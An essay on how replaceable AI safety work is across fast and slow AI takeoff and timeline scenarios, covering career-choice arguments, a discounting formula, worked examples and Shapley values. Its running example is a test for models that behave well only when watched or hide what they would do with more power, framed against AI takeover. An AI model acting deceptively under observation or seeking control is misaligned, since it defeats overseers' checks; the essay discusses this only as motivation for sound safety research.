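# Who would do AI safety work anyway? Replaceability across AI development scenarios

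## Replaceability and why it depends on the scenario

AI safety work is research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Anyone deciding whether to do or fund it has reason to ask how much of it would happen without them. The answer depends a good deal on how AI development goes.

Suppose a researcher spends a year building a test for deceptive behaviour, which shows whether an AI model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is checking. In one scenario, AI improves gradually and companies have already had trouble with models that mislead customers. A large laboratory would have built much the same test six months later, still years before the first model dangerous enough for the test to matter. In another scenario, AI goes from useful to overwhelming within a few months. No laboratory has planned such a test, so without the researcher there would be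 none when the first dangerous model arrives.

She does the same year's work in both worlds, but her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with her work and what would have happened without it, is small in the gradual world and possibly enormous in the sudden one. Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same work, in time for it to matter, if she had not. The default effort is the safety work that others would do in a given scenario without her contribution. In the gradual world, it includes the laboratory's later test.

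Neglectedness is how little effort a problem or scenario receives relative to what it could use. It often goes with low replaceability. According to 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, in a crowded area someone else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards. But equally neglected problems can differ in replaceability. Deception tests may be equally neglected in both worlds on the day the researcher starts, so she could not work out which world she is in by counting the people already working on them.

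Leverage is a contribution's expected impact if a given scenario is the actual one, before weighting by that scenario's probability. The test has far more leverage in the sudden world, but that alone does not settle what she should work on, since the sudden world might have a one in a hundred chance of being real.

Such worlds differ mainly in their timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines are how long it takes until AI can do a stated range of work, such as all AI research and development. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. AI could reach human level soon and then take a decade to go much further, or reach it late and then advance quickly, so the two need separate forecasts. Timelines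 determine how long people have to prepare before such systems exist, and takeoff speed determines how long they have once they can study the systems directly. The test is meant to help prevent AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes. It would be no use if a laboratory finished it after a takeover, so the definition of replaceability includes "in time for it to matter".

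### The career-choice debate

Discounting one's own work in this way comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The standard example is a surgeon. In *Replaceability*, Kaufman (2012) describes one who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 people. If she instead retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved in her remaining years.

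80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that began in 2012, at first drew a strong conclusion from such cases. In *Just what is making a difference*, a post the organisation now marks as out of date, its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that ethical careers attract many applicants, so anyone who turns down a job will be replaced by someone nearly as good. He concluded that most people make "almost zero" difference by taking such a job. Seb Farquhar applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs in 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect*. He argued that if one would-be banker declines a job, another will accept it, so accepting does less harm than it first appears, though still some.

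The philosopher William MacAskill gave the argument its academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would save nine, so she saves only one extra life a week. She would be much harder to replace as a donor in a lucrative job, because the next person in that job would probably give little away. The nine is illustrative; in estimating what a typical graduate could achieve, MacAskill assumes that half the benefit of the charity job would happen anyway. He concludes that the donor does 40 times as much good as the charity worker. Replaceability accounts for a factor of two. The rest comes from paying for two workers instead of one and from choosing a charity ten times as cost-effective.

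In July 2015 Todd withdrew the strong version and apologised for it, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He feared that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, 80,000 Hours among them. The argument establishes that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, he wrote, without establishing how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. (In a comment under a blog post by Ben Kuhn, Todd denied that 80,000 Hours had ever told people their net impact in a harmful job was zero. The 2015 apology concedes something close to it: that the organisation had at times suggested direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs.)

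Todd gave several reasons for the retreat. One is that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, so that a person who takes the job enlarges the workforce. The economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan had worked through this point a year earlier in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*. When one more person offers to work in a field, wages fall very slightly; employers hire a little more, and some other workers leave for other fields. If $e_d$ is the elasticity of labour demand (how strongly hiring responds to wages) and $e_s$ the elasticity of supply, the newcomer adds on average

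$$\frac{e_d}{e_s + e_d}$$

jobs, which is always between zero and one, and is one half when the elasticities are equal. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's tentative guesses run from close to zero where licences fix the number of posts, as for British barristers, through less than a half in banking and consultancy, to between a half and one in charities, whose workers do not readily leave for other fields. For very specialised organisations that struggle to find suitable people, the guess is close to one. The part of the newcomer's contribution that goes missing is displacement: the share that others offset by doing less because of it. Displacement is negative when a person's work draws others in, a case that the simple labour-market model leaves out.

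Kuhn went further in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointing out that some firms hire every candidate who clears a bar, so a new recruit takes nobody's place. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that firms raise the bar as people crowd into a sector, which moves the result back towards the supply-and-demand answer. His reply seems right for a mature industry, but a young field growing as fast as its managers can hire may take years to reach that result.

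The quality of the replacement matters too. Employers try to pick the best candidate, and in the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd thought it plausible that the top candidate would sometimes achieve twice as much as the next. In that case, replaceability removes at most half of the top candidate's impact.

The person who misses out on the job does something else. If she cares about the same problems, her new work counts too, so even a perfectly replaceable worker may add a whole person's effort to the field. Todd's 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already followed this chain of replacements past the first one. The chain can break when good jobs are scarce. Arden Koehler, who conducted the 2020 interview, observed that if a field has only a hundred good openings, the hundred-and-first person has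 nowhere useful to go. The displaced person may also have different priorities. In that case, *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues, taking the job mostly advances the displaced person's priorities rather than those of the person who took it.

Todd roughly guessed in 2020 that supply and demand cut a worker's impact by half on average. He advised people to worry more about how well they fit the job and how much the organisation achieves, where the uncertainties are larger than a factor of two. That is sensible advice for choosing between jobs, but it works badly for choosing between AI scenarios. Nobody advertised a post for building the deception test, so its replaceability depends on whether and when someone else would have thought of it, and we can learn little about that from the labour market. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that wider public concern in a slow takeoff could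 bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as went before. If that is even roughly right, default effort also varies between scenarios by far more than a factor of two.

### Same, later, or worse

"Someone else would have done it" covers several different situations. In the simplest, if the researcher hadn't built a test, someone else would have built an equally good one by the same date. The only loss from her absence would be the time that person spent building it.

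More often, others do similar work later. Norman Borlaug was an agronomist whose wheat strains helped end famine in South Asia. Carl Shulman argues, in a post first published on the 80,000 Hours blog, that other people would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries without him, partly because continued hunger would have pushed markets and governments to pay for the research. Borlaug brought the technology forward by years, which can still be worth a great deal. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, so ending it one day sooner would save about 2,139 lives.

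Malaria deaths come at a fairly steady rate, so each day of delay does about as much harm as the one before. A safety test, however, has a deadline. A six-month delay matters little if the dangerous model is four years away, but removes nearly all of the test's value if the model is three months away. The same delay by the same laboratory can therefore mean high replaceability in one scenario and none in another.

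In the remaining cases, others do similar work, but worse or for another purpose. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris describes changing his mind about several techniques for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. One was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He came to think that developers would use simple versions of these techniques anyway, but doubted that they would push them to their limits. On this view, early researchers contributed mostly by working out what those limits are. The same could happen with the deception test. A company worried about its customers might build a good test for models that give false answers about products, but never look for a model that conceals what it would do with more power. The researcher's impact would then be greater than if the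 company had fully replaced the work, but smaller than if nobody else had built a test.

The difference a person makes can even be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that a person who starts a project may prevent someone else from setting up a better one. If the laboratory drops its plans because the researcher's weaker test already exists, the researcher has done harm.

### Who might do the work instead

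Five kinds of replacer could plausibly step in for an individual safety researcher:

- AI companies, which have the models and the engineers. They are the likeliest to build a test that also makes the product better, and they can do so quickly once they see a reason to.
- Governments, which can pay for research, run tests of their own, or require companies to run them. Laws take time to pass, so governments should count for more in slow scenarios than in fast ones.
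- Customers and insurers. A bank that buys an AI system, or an insurer that covers the bank's losses, will hardly write a deception test, though either can refuse to sign until the seller has one.
- Later safety researchers, who will probably be more numerous and will have the actual systems to study. They can replace today's work only if there is a "later" before the danger comes.
- AI systems themselves, once they can do safety research. They might do in weeks what takes the researcher a year, but people would have to trust the results, and trust is hardest to give where the research is about deception.

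The work of these replacers overlaps, so adding it up would count some of it twice. For example, if an insurer demands a test and a company builds it, that is one test, not two. Each replacer also needs to notice the problem first, which is why Shlegeris holds that choosing a research project in a slow takeoff depends on predicting "what things will be obvious to whom when".

### Why nobody can observe the counterfactual

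Once the researcher publishes her test, the laboratory has less reason to build one, so if it never does, we still can't tell whether it would have built one without her. If it releases a test six months later, it may have copied hers. 80,000 Hours advises job-seekers to ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them, and a safety researcher can similarly ask a laboratory about its plans. But the laboratory may not know, and its plans will change with events. Effective Altruism Concepts' *counterfactual considerations* notes that counterfactuals in general are often hard to evaluate even after the act.

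Medicine handles this difficulty by treating a random half of a group and comparing the two halves. Shulman notes that no test this direct exists for a single research contribution. Independent discoveries come closest. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774, so *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* concludes that Scheele's priority was worth fairly little, however important oxygen was. We can see the two-year delay only because Priestley was working independently. When news spreads quickly, the second discoverer reads about the result and stops, and the record looks the same as if nobody else had been close.

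The remaining evidence is indirect. Formal reasoning shows how guesses about default effort, deadlines and probabilities combine into a discount, but it cannot supply the guesses. Economic arguments can identify safety work that companies would have reason to pay for, but cannot show that they would do it. Experts can estimate how a scenario would go without extra effort. Shulman reports a precedent in HIV research, where a panel asked specialists how likely a vaccine was to succeed before some substitute made it unnecessary. Such estimates are still opinions, and there is no earlier AI transition to check them against.

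Replaceability depends on how much safety work others will be doing by the time it is needed, but counts of safety researchers and papers measure only today's effort. Past responses to shocks are better evidence of later effort because they show how fast companies and governments act after a visible failure, at least when the failure leaves time to respond. Histories of particular research lines can show how long companies took to adopt work that others had started, though the early work may itself have caused the adoption. There is little history of AI systems replacing human safety researchers, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments that give AI systems safety research to do and check the results.

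## How to discount impact for work others would do

A researcher who cannot tell which scenario she is in can estimate what her work would add in each one, multiply each estimate by the scenario's probability, and add up the results. Estimating what she would add is the hard part, because it depends on how much others do and how they respond to her.

### The formula

Let $p_i$ be the probability of scenario $i$, and let $S_i(E)$ be the chance of avoiding AI takeover in that scenario if total effort before the deadline is $E$, measured in, say, researcher-years. Without her, others would put in the default effort $E_i$. If she adds a small amount $x$ and others don't change their effort in response, the chance of success rises by about $x\,S_i'(E_i)$, where $S_i'$, the slope of $S_i$, is the extra chance of success per additional unit of effort.

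People may react, though. If displacement is $d_i$, total effort rises by only $(1-d_i)x$, and her expected counterfactual impact becomes

$$x\sum_i p_i\,S_i'(E_i)\,(1-d_i).$$

Other people therefore lower her impact in two ways. High default effort usually makes the slope $S'$ small, because others have already taken the most useful projects. Displacement then removes part of the impact that remains.

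A researcher can mistakenly discount her impact twice for the same people. Suppose a hundred people will be working on deception tests by the time anyone needs one. She reasons, correctly, that one more person adds little. She then discounts again because one of the hundred would surely have built her particular test. But if that person finds the test already built and moves to the next-best safety project, total effort has still gone up by one researcher, so displacement, $d$, is zero. The low slope already accounts for her real contribution being the next-best project. Displacement reaches one only if the other person leaves safety work altogether, for instance to go back to building products.

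At $d=1$, others offset the contribution completely, and the scenario adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is. A company that aims for a fixed level of safety and stops there would come close to this. When $d$ is below zero, a contribution increases total effort by more than the contributor puts in. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) works through hypothetical cases of positive and negative displacement from malaria charity. In one, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, and Britain's aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them. If the department has no other use for the money, the foundation's impact is $500,000 worth of nets, so displacement is 0.5. If the department spends the freed money on something half as valuable, the impact is $750,000 and displacement is 0.25. In another case, the foundation's $1 million attracts $400,000 from the Gates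 Foundation, which would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. The impact is then $1.2 million, and displacement is −0.2.

### A worked example

To get numbers out of the formula, we need a shape for $S$. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when we have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. If a problem is as likely to take between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000, then going from 10 to 100 buys the same chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000. With $S = a\log E$ the slope is $a/E$, so a researcher-year on top of 100 others is worth a hundredth of a researcher-year on top of one. (This can hold only over a middle range, since no chance of success can exceed 100%.)

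In an illustrative example, a fast takeoff has a probability of 20% and a default effort of 1, and a slow takeoff has a probability of 80% and a default effort of 100. The constant $a$ is the same in both, so it can be left out. Each unit of her effort then adds $0.2 \times 1/1 = 0.2$ to the sum in the fast world and $0.8 \times 1/100 = 0.008$ in the slow world. The fast world counts for 25 times as much, even though it is only a quarter as likely.

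| Assumption about the slow world | Fast world's contribution | Slow world's contribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 100, no displacement | 0.2 | 0.008 | 25 |
| Effort 100, displacement of one half | 0.2 | 0.004 | 50 |
| Effort 100, each unit draws in another ($d=-1$) | 0.2 | 0.016 | 12.5 |
| Effort 4, no displacement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Effort equally likely to be 2 or 198, no displacement | 0.2 | 0.202 | about 1 |

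Adding 50% displacement in the slow world doubles the ratio, but default effort has a much larger effect. If slow-world effort is 4 rather than 100, her work has the same impact in both worlds. With effort at 100, displacement alone would equalize them only if each unit of her work drew in another 24 units of other people's work.

The last row has the same average effort as the first, 100 units, but the fast world no longer has an advantage. Under logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt notes, the quantity to average is $1/E$, and a 50% chance that hardly anyone does the work dominates that average. A researcher who is unsure about default effort should therefore worry less about the central estimate than about the chance that few others will help. Cotton-Barratt and Ord guess that a slow takeoff would bring perhaps hundreds of times more work, but this would justify a ratio well above 25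 only if we could be fairly sure of it.

The slope also overstates the effect of a large contribution in a nearly empty field. Adding one whole unit to the fast world doubles its effort, and returns begin to fall before the full unit has been added. Comparing whole units instead of slopes lowers the ratio from 25 to about 17.

The advice changes as a funder or movement with many units shifts them between scenarios. If returns are logarithmic and work helps only in the scenario it is meant for, the best division of a fixed total gives each scenario a share equal to its probability. In the example, about 20 of the 101 units should go to the fast world and 81 to the slow one. An extra unit is worth so much in the fast world only because that world has 1 unit instead of 20. Ord similarly argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters for what each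 person does, and matters more for the whole portfolio of work. However, models of the portfolio can leave out displacement. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, for example, assumes that a single funder controls all of the community's money for reducing AI risk, so no other funders in the community can react.

### What Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed

Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to timelines. He compared AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, and multiplied three ratios: how likely the early scenario was relative to the late one, how relevant work done at the time would be in each, and how much work each would receive before AI arrived. The median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done at the time was 1.5 times as relevant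 to early AI, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

That result is fragile. Eight people estimated the probability and five estimated each of the other figures. The probability ratio ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, the relevance ratio from 0.5 to 3 and the effort ratio from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest guess for all three makes work on late AI about eight times as valuable, while using the highest makes work on early AI about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude. He also warned that the result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The probabilities are now eleven years old and reflect a time when, in his words, "almost everyone" agreed that AI was much more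 likely to come later, but the method doesn't depend on them.

### Groundwork and growth

Some early work, called groundwork here, is valuable mainly because it makes later safety work more productive. For example, a good library for running deception tests saves time for every researcher who uses it, so it is more useful if many researchers join the field later.

Let $A$ be the productivity of each unit of effort, so that $S = a\log(A \cdot E)$. Since this equals $a\log A + a\log E$, a small improvement in $A$ gains $a/A$ per unit of improvement, whatever $E$ is. In the slow world, the improvement helps a hundred researchers, but each one's work matters less at the margin, and the two effects cancel exactly. The worlds are then ranked by their probabilities. In the worked example, groundwork is worth four times as much in the slow world as in the fast one, whereas direct work was worth 25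 times less in the slow world.

The cancelling is exact only if returns are logarithmic. If returns fall faster than that, perhaps because a hundred researchers would have nearly solved the problem anyway, groundwork helps less in the crowded world. Groundwork is also replaceable, since a field of a hundred people will probably write its own libraries. If the field would raise $A$ to 4 without her while productivity in the fast world stays at 1, the same improvement is worth $0.8/4 = 0.2$ in the slow world, and the two worlds are equal again. Groundwork therefore avoids the discount for crowding only where later researchers would use it but would not have produced it themselves early on.

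Recruiting has a similar effect through displacement. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, safety work grows exponentially from earlier work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the danger arrives. If the work done so far is $h$ and it will have grown to $E$ by the deadline, one unit today becomes $E/h$ units later, so $1-d$ equals $E/h$. Multiplying this by the slope, $a/E$, gives $a/h$, which doesn't depend on $E$. The researchers' median guess was that three times as much work had so far gone to the late scenario as to the early one. With their probabilities, that made work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

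Cotton-Barratt thought both models were too extreme and the truth was somewhere between them. Exponential growth until the deadline is a strong assumption, since fields run out of interested people and funders run out of money.

In July 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* made a broader case for recruiting. (An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Ord argued that we are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so research aimed at a specific one may turn out to address the wrong danger or pursue the wrong solution. He thought it quite plausible that such research, done early, was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Growth, better training and changes of course benefit from happening early because they have more time to produce results. He suggested that an hour spent early on building a movement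 could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

In the worked example, the slow world has a hundred times as much default effort as the fast world. If each hour spent recruiting leads to a hundred hours of work by recruits, that is just enough to make up for the difference. In the fast world, time may run out before the recruits have learned anything useful.

Ord's "less than a tenth" already includes the chance that others would have done the research anyway, so applying the formula's discounts to it counts that chance twice. Ord was also planning for human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, based on the median answers in a survey of experts. He recommended about a decade of growth and direction-setting, followed by more research on specific risks. During that decade, which ended in 2024, he allowed for some early research if it helped show which risks were credible or win academic respect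 for the field.

### When low effort does not mean high leverage

So far a scenario with few people in it has always had a steep slope. There are several ways for that to fail.

Some work achieves nothing until there is enough of it. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer with a lump of hardened magma in her field that takes two people to lift. The first person to arrive can't move it alone, so the second seems to do all the work. If the farmer judged the next worker by the first one's output, she would never hire anybody. Suppose a safety project succeeds only when total effort passes some threshold between 50 and 150 units, with every point equally likely. One more unit has a one in a hundred chance of completing the project if others have contributed 100 units, but no chance if they have contributed only 1, so extra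 effort helps here only when others are already contributing a lot.

This result holds only if we know roughly where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude, the chance of success again rises with the logarithm of effort, and the earlier conclusions about the neglected world still apply.

Some work has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, in which each storey has to wait for the one below. Suppose a safety method takes four stages of a year each and human-level AI is three years away. If takeoff then lasts three months, nobody can finish, and starting now achieves nothing. If it lasts two years, newcomers can finish the method, provided someone has already done the first two stages. The early researcher then has great leverage despite the many others, because none of them can go back and start sooner. Ord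 was less certain of this effect than of any other he listed, and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the quantity of later work to outweigh this effect, partly because a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential work.

Some scenarios may also have little risk to remove. If the default risk of takeover is 2% in one scenario and 40% in another, no contribution can reduce it by more than two percentage points in the first. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, expects takeover risk to be lower on longer timelines, which limits how much extra work can achieve there and favours a focus on short timelines. But in a very fast takeoff, safety work may make little difference. $S$ is then low and flat, and an extra researcher adds almost nothing,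 however few others there are. In the worked example, the fast world loses its advantage if the same proportional increase in effort raises the chance of success there by less than a twenty-fifth as much as in the slow world.

Forethought also multiplies any reduction in risk by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Two of the note's contributors separately estimated that this value is 29% and 54% higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027. On the higher estimate, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the later scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the earlier one. The contributors say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Even if we accept the higher estimate, a factor of 1.5 would only reduce a ratio of 25 to about 17.

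The reasoning above treats the probabilities of fast and slow takeoff as fixed, but some work makes a slow takeoff more likely. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a broad strategy. In the worked example, moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow gains about as much as a quarter of a unit of direct work in the fast world.

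### What a head start is worth

If a laboratory would have finished an equally good deception test $T$ years after the researcher, the value of her work is only that of having the test $T$ years sooner.

With a deadline, the value of having the test earlier is the test's full value multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls within the lead. If the first dangerous model has a chance $h$ of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within a lead of $T$ years is $1-(1-h)^T$. At an illustrative 5% a year, this is about 10% for a two-year lead and about 40% for a ten-year lead. A two-year lead is therefore worth about a tenth of the test's full value, the same as if displacement were 90%.

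Assuming a steady 5% overstates the value of the two-year lead if AI develops gradually, because laboratories would probably see the danger approaching and finish the work in time. It understates the lead's value if AI develops suddenly, because most of the risk may fall within those two years.

Her impact also includes any time the laboratory's engineers save and then spend on other safety problems. If other researchers were waiting for a test before they could begin, their work moves forward too, but only by the time the lack of a test would have delayed them. For example, if a project also needs a model that won't be built for three years, getting the test two years early doesn't help the project start sooner.

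### Joint work and Shapley values

Some critics think that the difference one person makes is the wrong thing to measure when an outcome depends on several people. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so the world would still have had it if one of them had never lived. Sempere points out that each then has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though together they produced calculus. He applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

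The sum can also be too high. In Sempere's example, which he credits to a forum user, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both choose the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than 10, but the world gets 15 units instead of 20.

Sempere proposes dividing the credit by Shapley values, a method from the mathematics of cooperation. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and record how much the total rises when each one arrives. A participant's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival. For a set $N$ of $n$ participants, where $v(C)$ is what a group $C$ would achieve alone, participant $i$ receives

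$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The values always add up to the total achieved, and participants who contribute equally receive equal amounts. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. Each of the ten people who released the model gets a tenth of the blame for the damage. Alice and Bob get 7.5 each from the joint project and 10 each from the separate ones, so both now prefer the choice that is better for the world.

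The usual reply is that individual impacts aren't meant to add up to the group's impact. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018) considers four organisations that are all necessary for a benefit $x$. Removing any one of them would lose $x$, so each has a counterfactual impact of $x$. Removing all four at once would also lose $x$, so their joint impact is $x$ too. These results are consistent because individual and joint impact are different measures. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a debater wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for her are each responsible for the whole win.

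Dividing the credit can also lead to bad decisions. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, described in Philosophy Now, four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save fifty alone elsewhere. Her share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so if she compares that with fifty she will leave, and fifty more people will die than if she had stayed. Shapley values can mislead in the same way if someone treats settled decisions as open. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete it, for a total of 15, or fund her own, for a total of 10. If she still counts her share of the joint project as 7.5, she picks the worse option. To avoid this, she has to treat Bob's payment as a given, which makes her Shapley value the same as her counterfactual impact.

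Parfit once accepted part of the critics' case, arguing in a book that it was a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. He took this back in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), and said that we never need to appeal to those effects.

For someone choosing between scenarios, the reply seems right. Shapley values give each person a share of the early, highly productive work as well as the last unit, so they make crowded scenarios look better than they are for a newcomer. In the earlier example, the fast world has one other researcher and the slow world has a hundred. If success rises with $\log(1+E)$, so that no effort brings no success, the fast world is worth about 10 times as much as the slow one by an additional researcher's counterfactual impact. By her Shapley value it is worth only about 3 times as much, although the effect of her decision is the same.

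Shapley values are also harder to estimate. Côté and Steuwer think Shapley values would in principle handle cases like the farmer's, but would require far more information than anyone has about aid projects. With ten participants there are 1,024 possible groups, and the calculation requires knowing what each group would have achieved.

The critics are right about people who can still coordinate. If Bob has not yet paid, he and Alice can compare 20 with 15 and agree to fund separate projects without using Shapley values. Five researchers deciding together whether to start a project that needs all five can apply the formula to the group, comparing what happens if they all take part with what happens if none do. If each researcher considered joining alone, with nobody else on the project, each would find that joining achieved nothing.

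## Arguments that fast or early AI transitions are the neglected ones

The worked example gave a slow takeoff a hundred times as much default effort as a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made the original case for such a gap in 2014. They argued that in a slow takeoff people would see the danger coming, and support for safety work could easily match or exceed support for work on climate change. Researchers would also know what sort of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. In a fast takeoff there is no time for either, so little safety work would be added after it starts.

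From this they concluded that technical researchers can reasonably plan for a fast takeoff, because that is where early work matters most.

For broad strategy, however, they advised against assuming a fast takeoff. A deception test barely changes the chance of a fast takeoff, but decisions about which kinds of AI to encourage partly determine whether one happens. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff from the outset leaves out the benefit of slowing it down.

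Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be harder to understand and control than one with a clearer design, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff has good reason to oppose it. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be reason enough to prefer neuromorphic AI.

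Research and strategy are not always clearly distinct. They also worried that safety researchers who describe the power of self-improving AI could encourage developers to build it. The "hundreds of times" figure is a guess about how society would react. It holds only if the public becomes alarmed, the alarm leads to funding, and the funding produces useful research before the deadline.

### Who does the research in each world

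In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, from April 2022, Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed affects who does the alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people already worried about existential risk do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems have alignment problems first, and industry assigns many people to work on them. Today's safety researchers are then in a "weird collaboration across time" with a larger group who will do most of the work later, and who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead.

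If the AI transition is fast, a researcher can pick an unsolved technical problem and try to solve it, but if it is slow, she first has to guess which parts of the problem industry will leave alone.

Such gaps weaken the case for concentrating on fast takeoffs, though Shlegeris doesn't say so. The figure of 100 units for the slow world combines all safety work. Suppose 99 of those units address models that mislead customers, and one addresses models that hide what they would do with more power. For someone working on the second problem, default effort is 1, the same as in the fast world. If that problem matters as much as the fast world's problems do, the slow world counts for four times as much, because it is four times as likely. If that person has only an even chance of picking the problem that industry will neglect, the slow world still counts for about twice as much.

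But that estimate of her chances may be too optimistic. Shlegeris misjudged which techniques developers would try on their own, even though he had thought about the question more than most people.

### Fast is not the same as early

Most of the later argument has been about timelines rather than takeoff speed, and the two are easy to confuse. If AI reaches human level in 2027 but takes another decade to go further, few people will be ready at the start, though many could join while there is still work to do.

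Even so, early transitions may tend to be fast. Forethought's 2026 note, by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives two reasons to expect longer timelines to come with slower takeoffs. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production, and it will probably automate the quicker of these processes first. The speedup in an early transition would therefore come mainly from better software, while a later one would depend more on building chip factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to get past it.

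A later takeoff could also be a faster one. If AI lacks an idea rather than hardware, someone who has the idea in 2045 will have far more computing power to run it on than someone who has it in 2027. A correlation between early and fast transitions seems plausible for mechanisms of the first kind, but it is too weak to justify assuming that an early transition must also be sudden.

### What more time would bring

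Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If the total amount of safety work, past and new, grew at that rate, it would be 2 to 6 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large at the end of 2045. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more year of research would fall by the same factor.

These ratios leave out governments and companies that start work because the danger has become obvious, so the real gap could be wider. It could also be narrower, especially for very long timelines. If investors lose interest in AI for a decade, they may lose interest in AI safety as well. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that after enough years without a transformation, people may regard those who warned of one as discredited. Very short and very long timelines might then both be more neglected than those in between.

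Other arguments for focusing on early AI have little to do with how many people are working on it. If AI comes soon, we have a fair idea of which companies will build it, what methods they will use and who will be in government. The safety community also has close ties to the leading companies, and it would probably find a government project or a Chinese one harder to influence. A war or a pandemic could also disrupt plans for the distant future before they have any effect.

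However, people learn more about AI over time, and many of those who worry about it are young. A student with no experience can do little about AI that arrives next year, even if few others are working on the problem, but she might hold a senior post by 2040.

### Forethought's three scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

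| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely developer | A leading American company of today | Probably American, but perhaps a new company, a government project or China | America or China, about equally likely |
| Society's experience of AI | Much as in early 2026, with limited use outside software | Nearly a decade of adapting to it | AI is deeply built into the economy |
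| Safety community | Rich, but unable to spend most of its money well in time | More money and more people | Two more decades of learning and saving, perhaps in a crowded field |
| Takeoff after automation | Rapid | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

On longer timelines, Forethought expects governments, philanthropists and other institutions to have noticed the risk of AI takeover and begun spending on it. If takeoff is also slower, these institutions can increase their spending after it starts. They will probably understand the problem better too, so their money will achieve more. Forethought concludes that the world is then more likely to deal with the risk without help from the people who worry about it today.

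Those people would also have more to offer by then, since they can invest their money, train new researchers, start large projects and learn from their mistakes. Whether this growth favours long timelines depends on whose impact we are measuring. For one researcher deciding how to spend this year, nearly all future growth is other people's work, which makes her year less valuable. A whole movement would produce much of the growth itself, so that part counts towards its impact.

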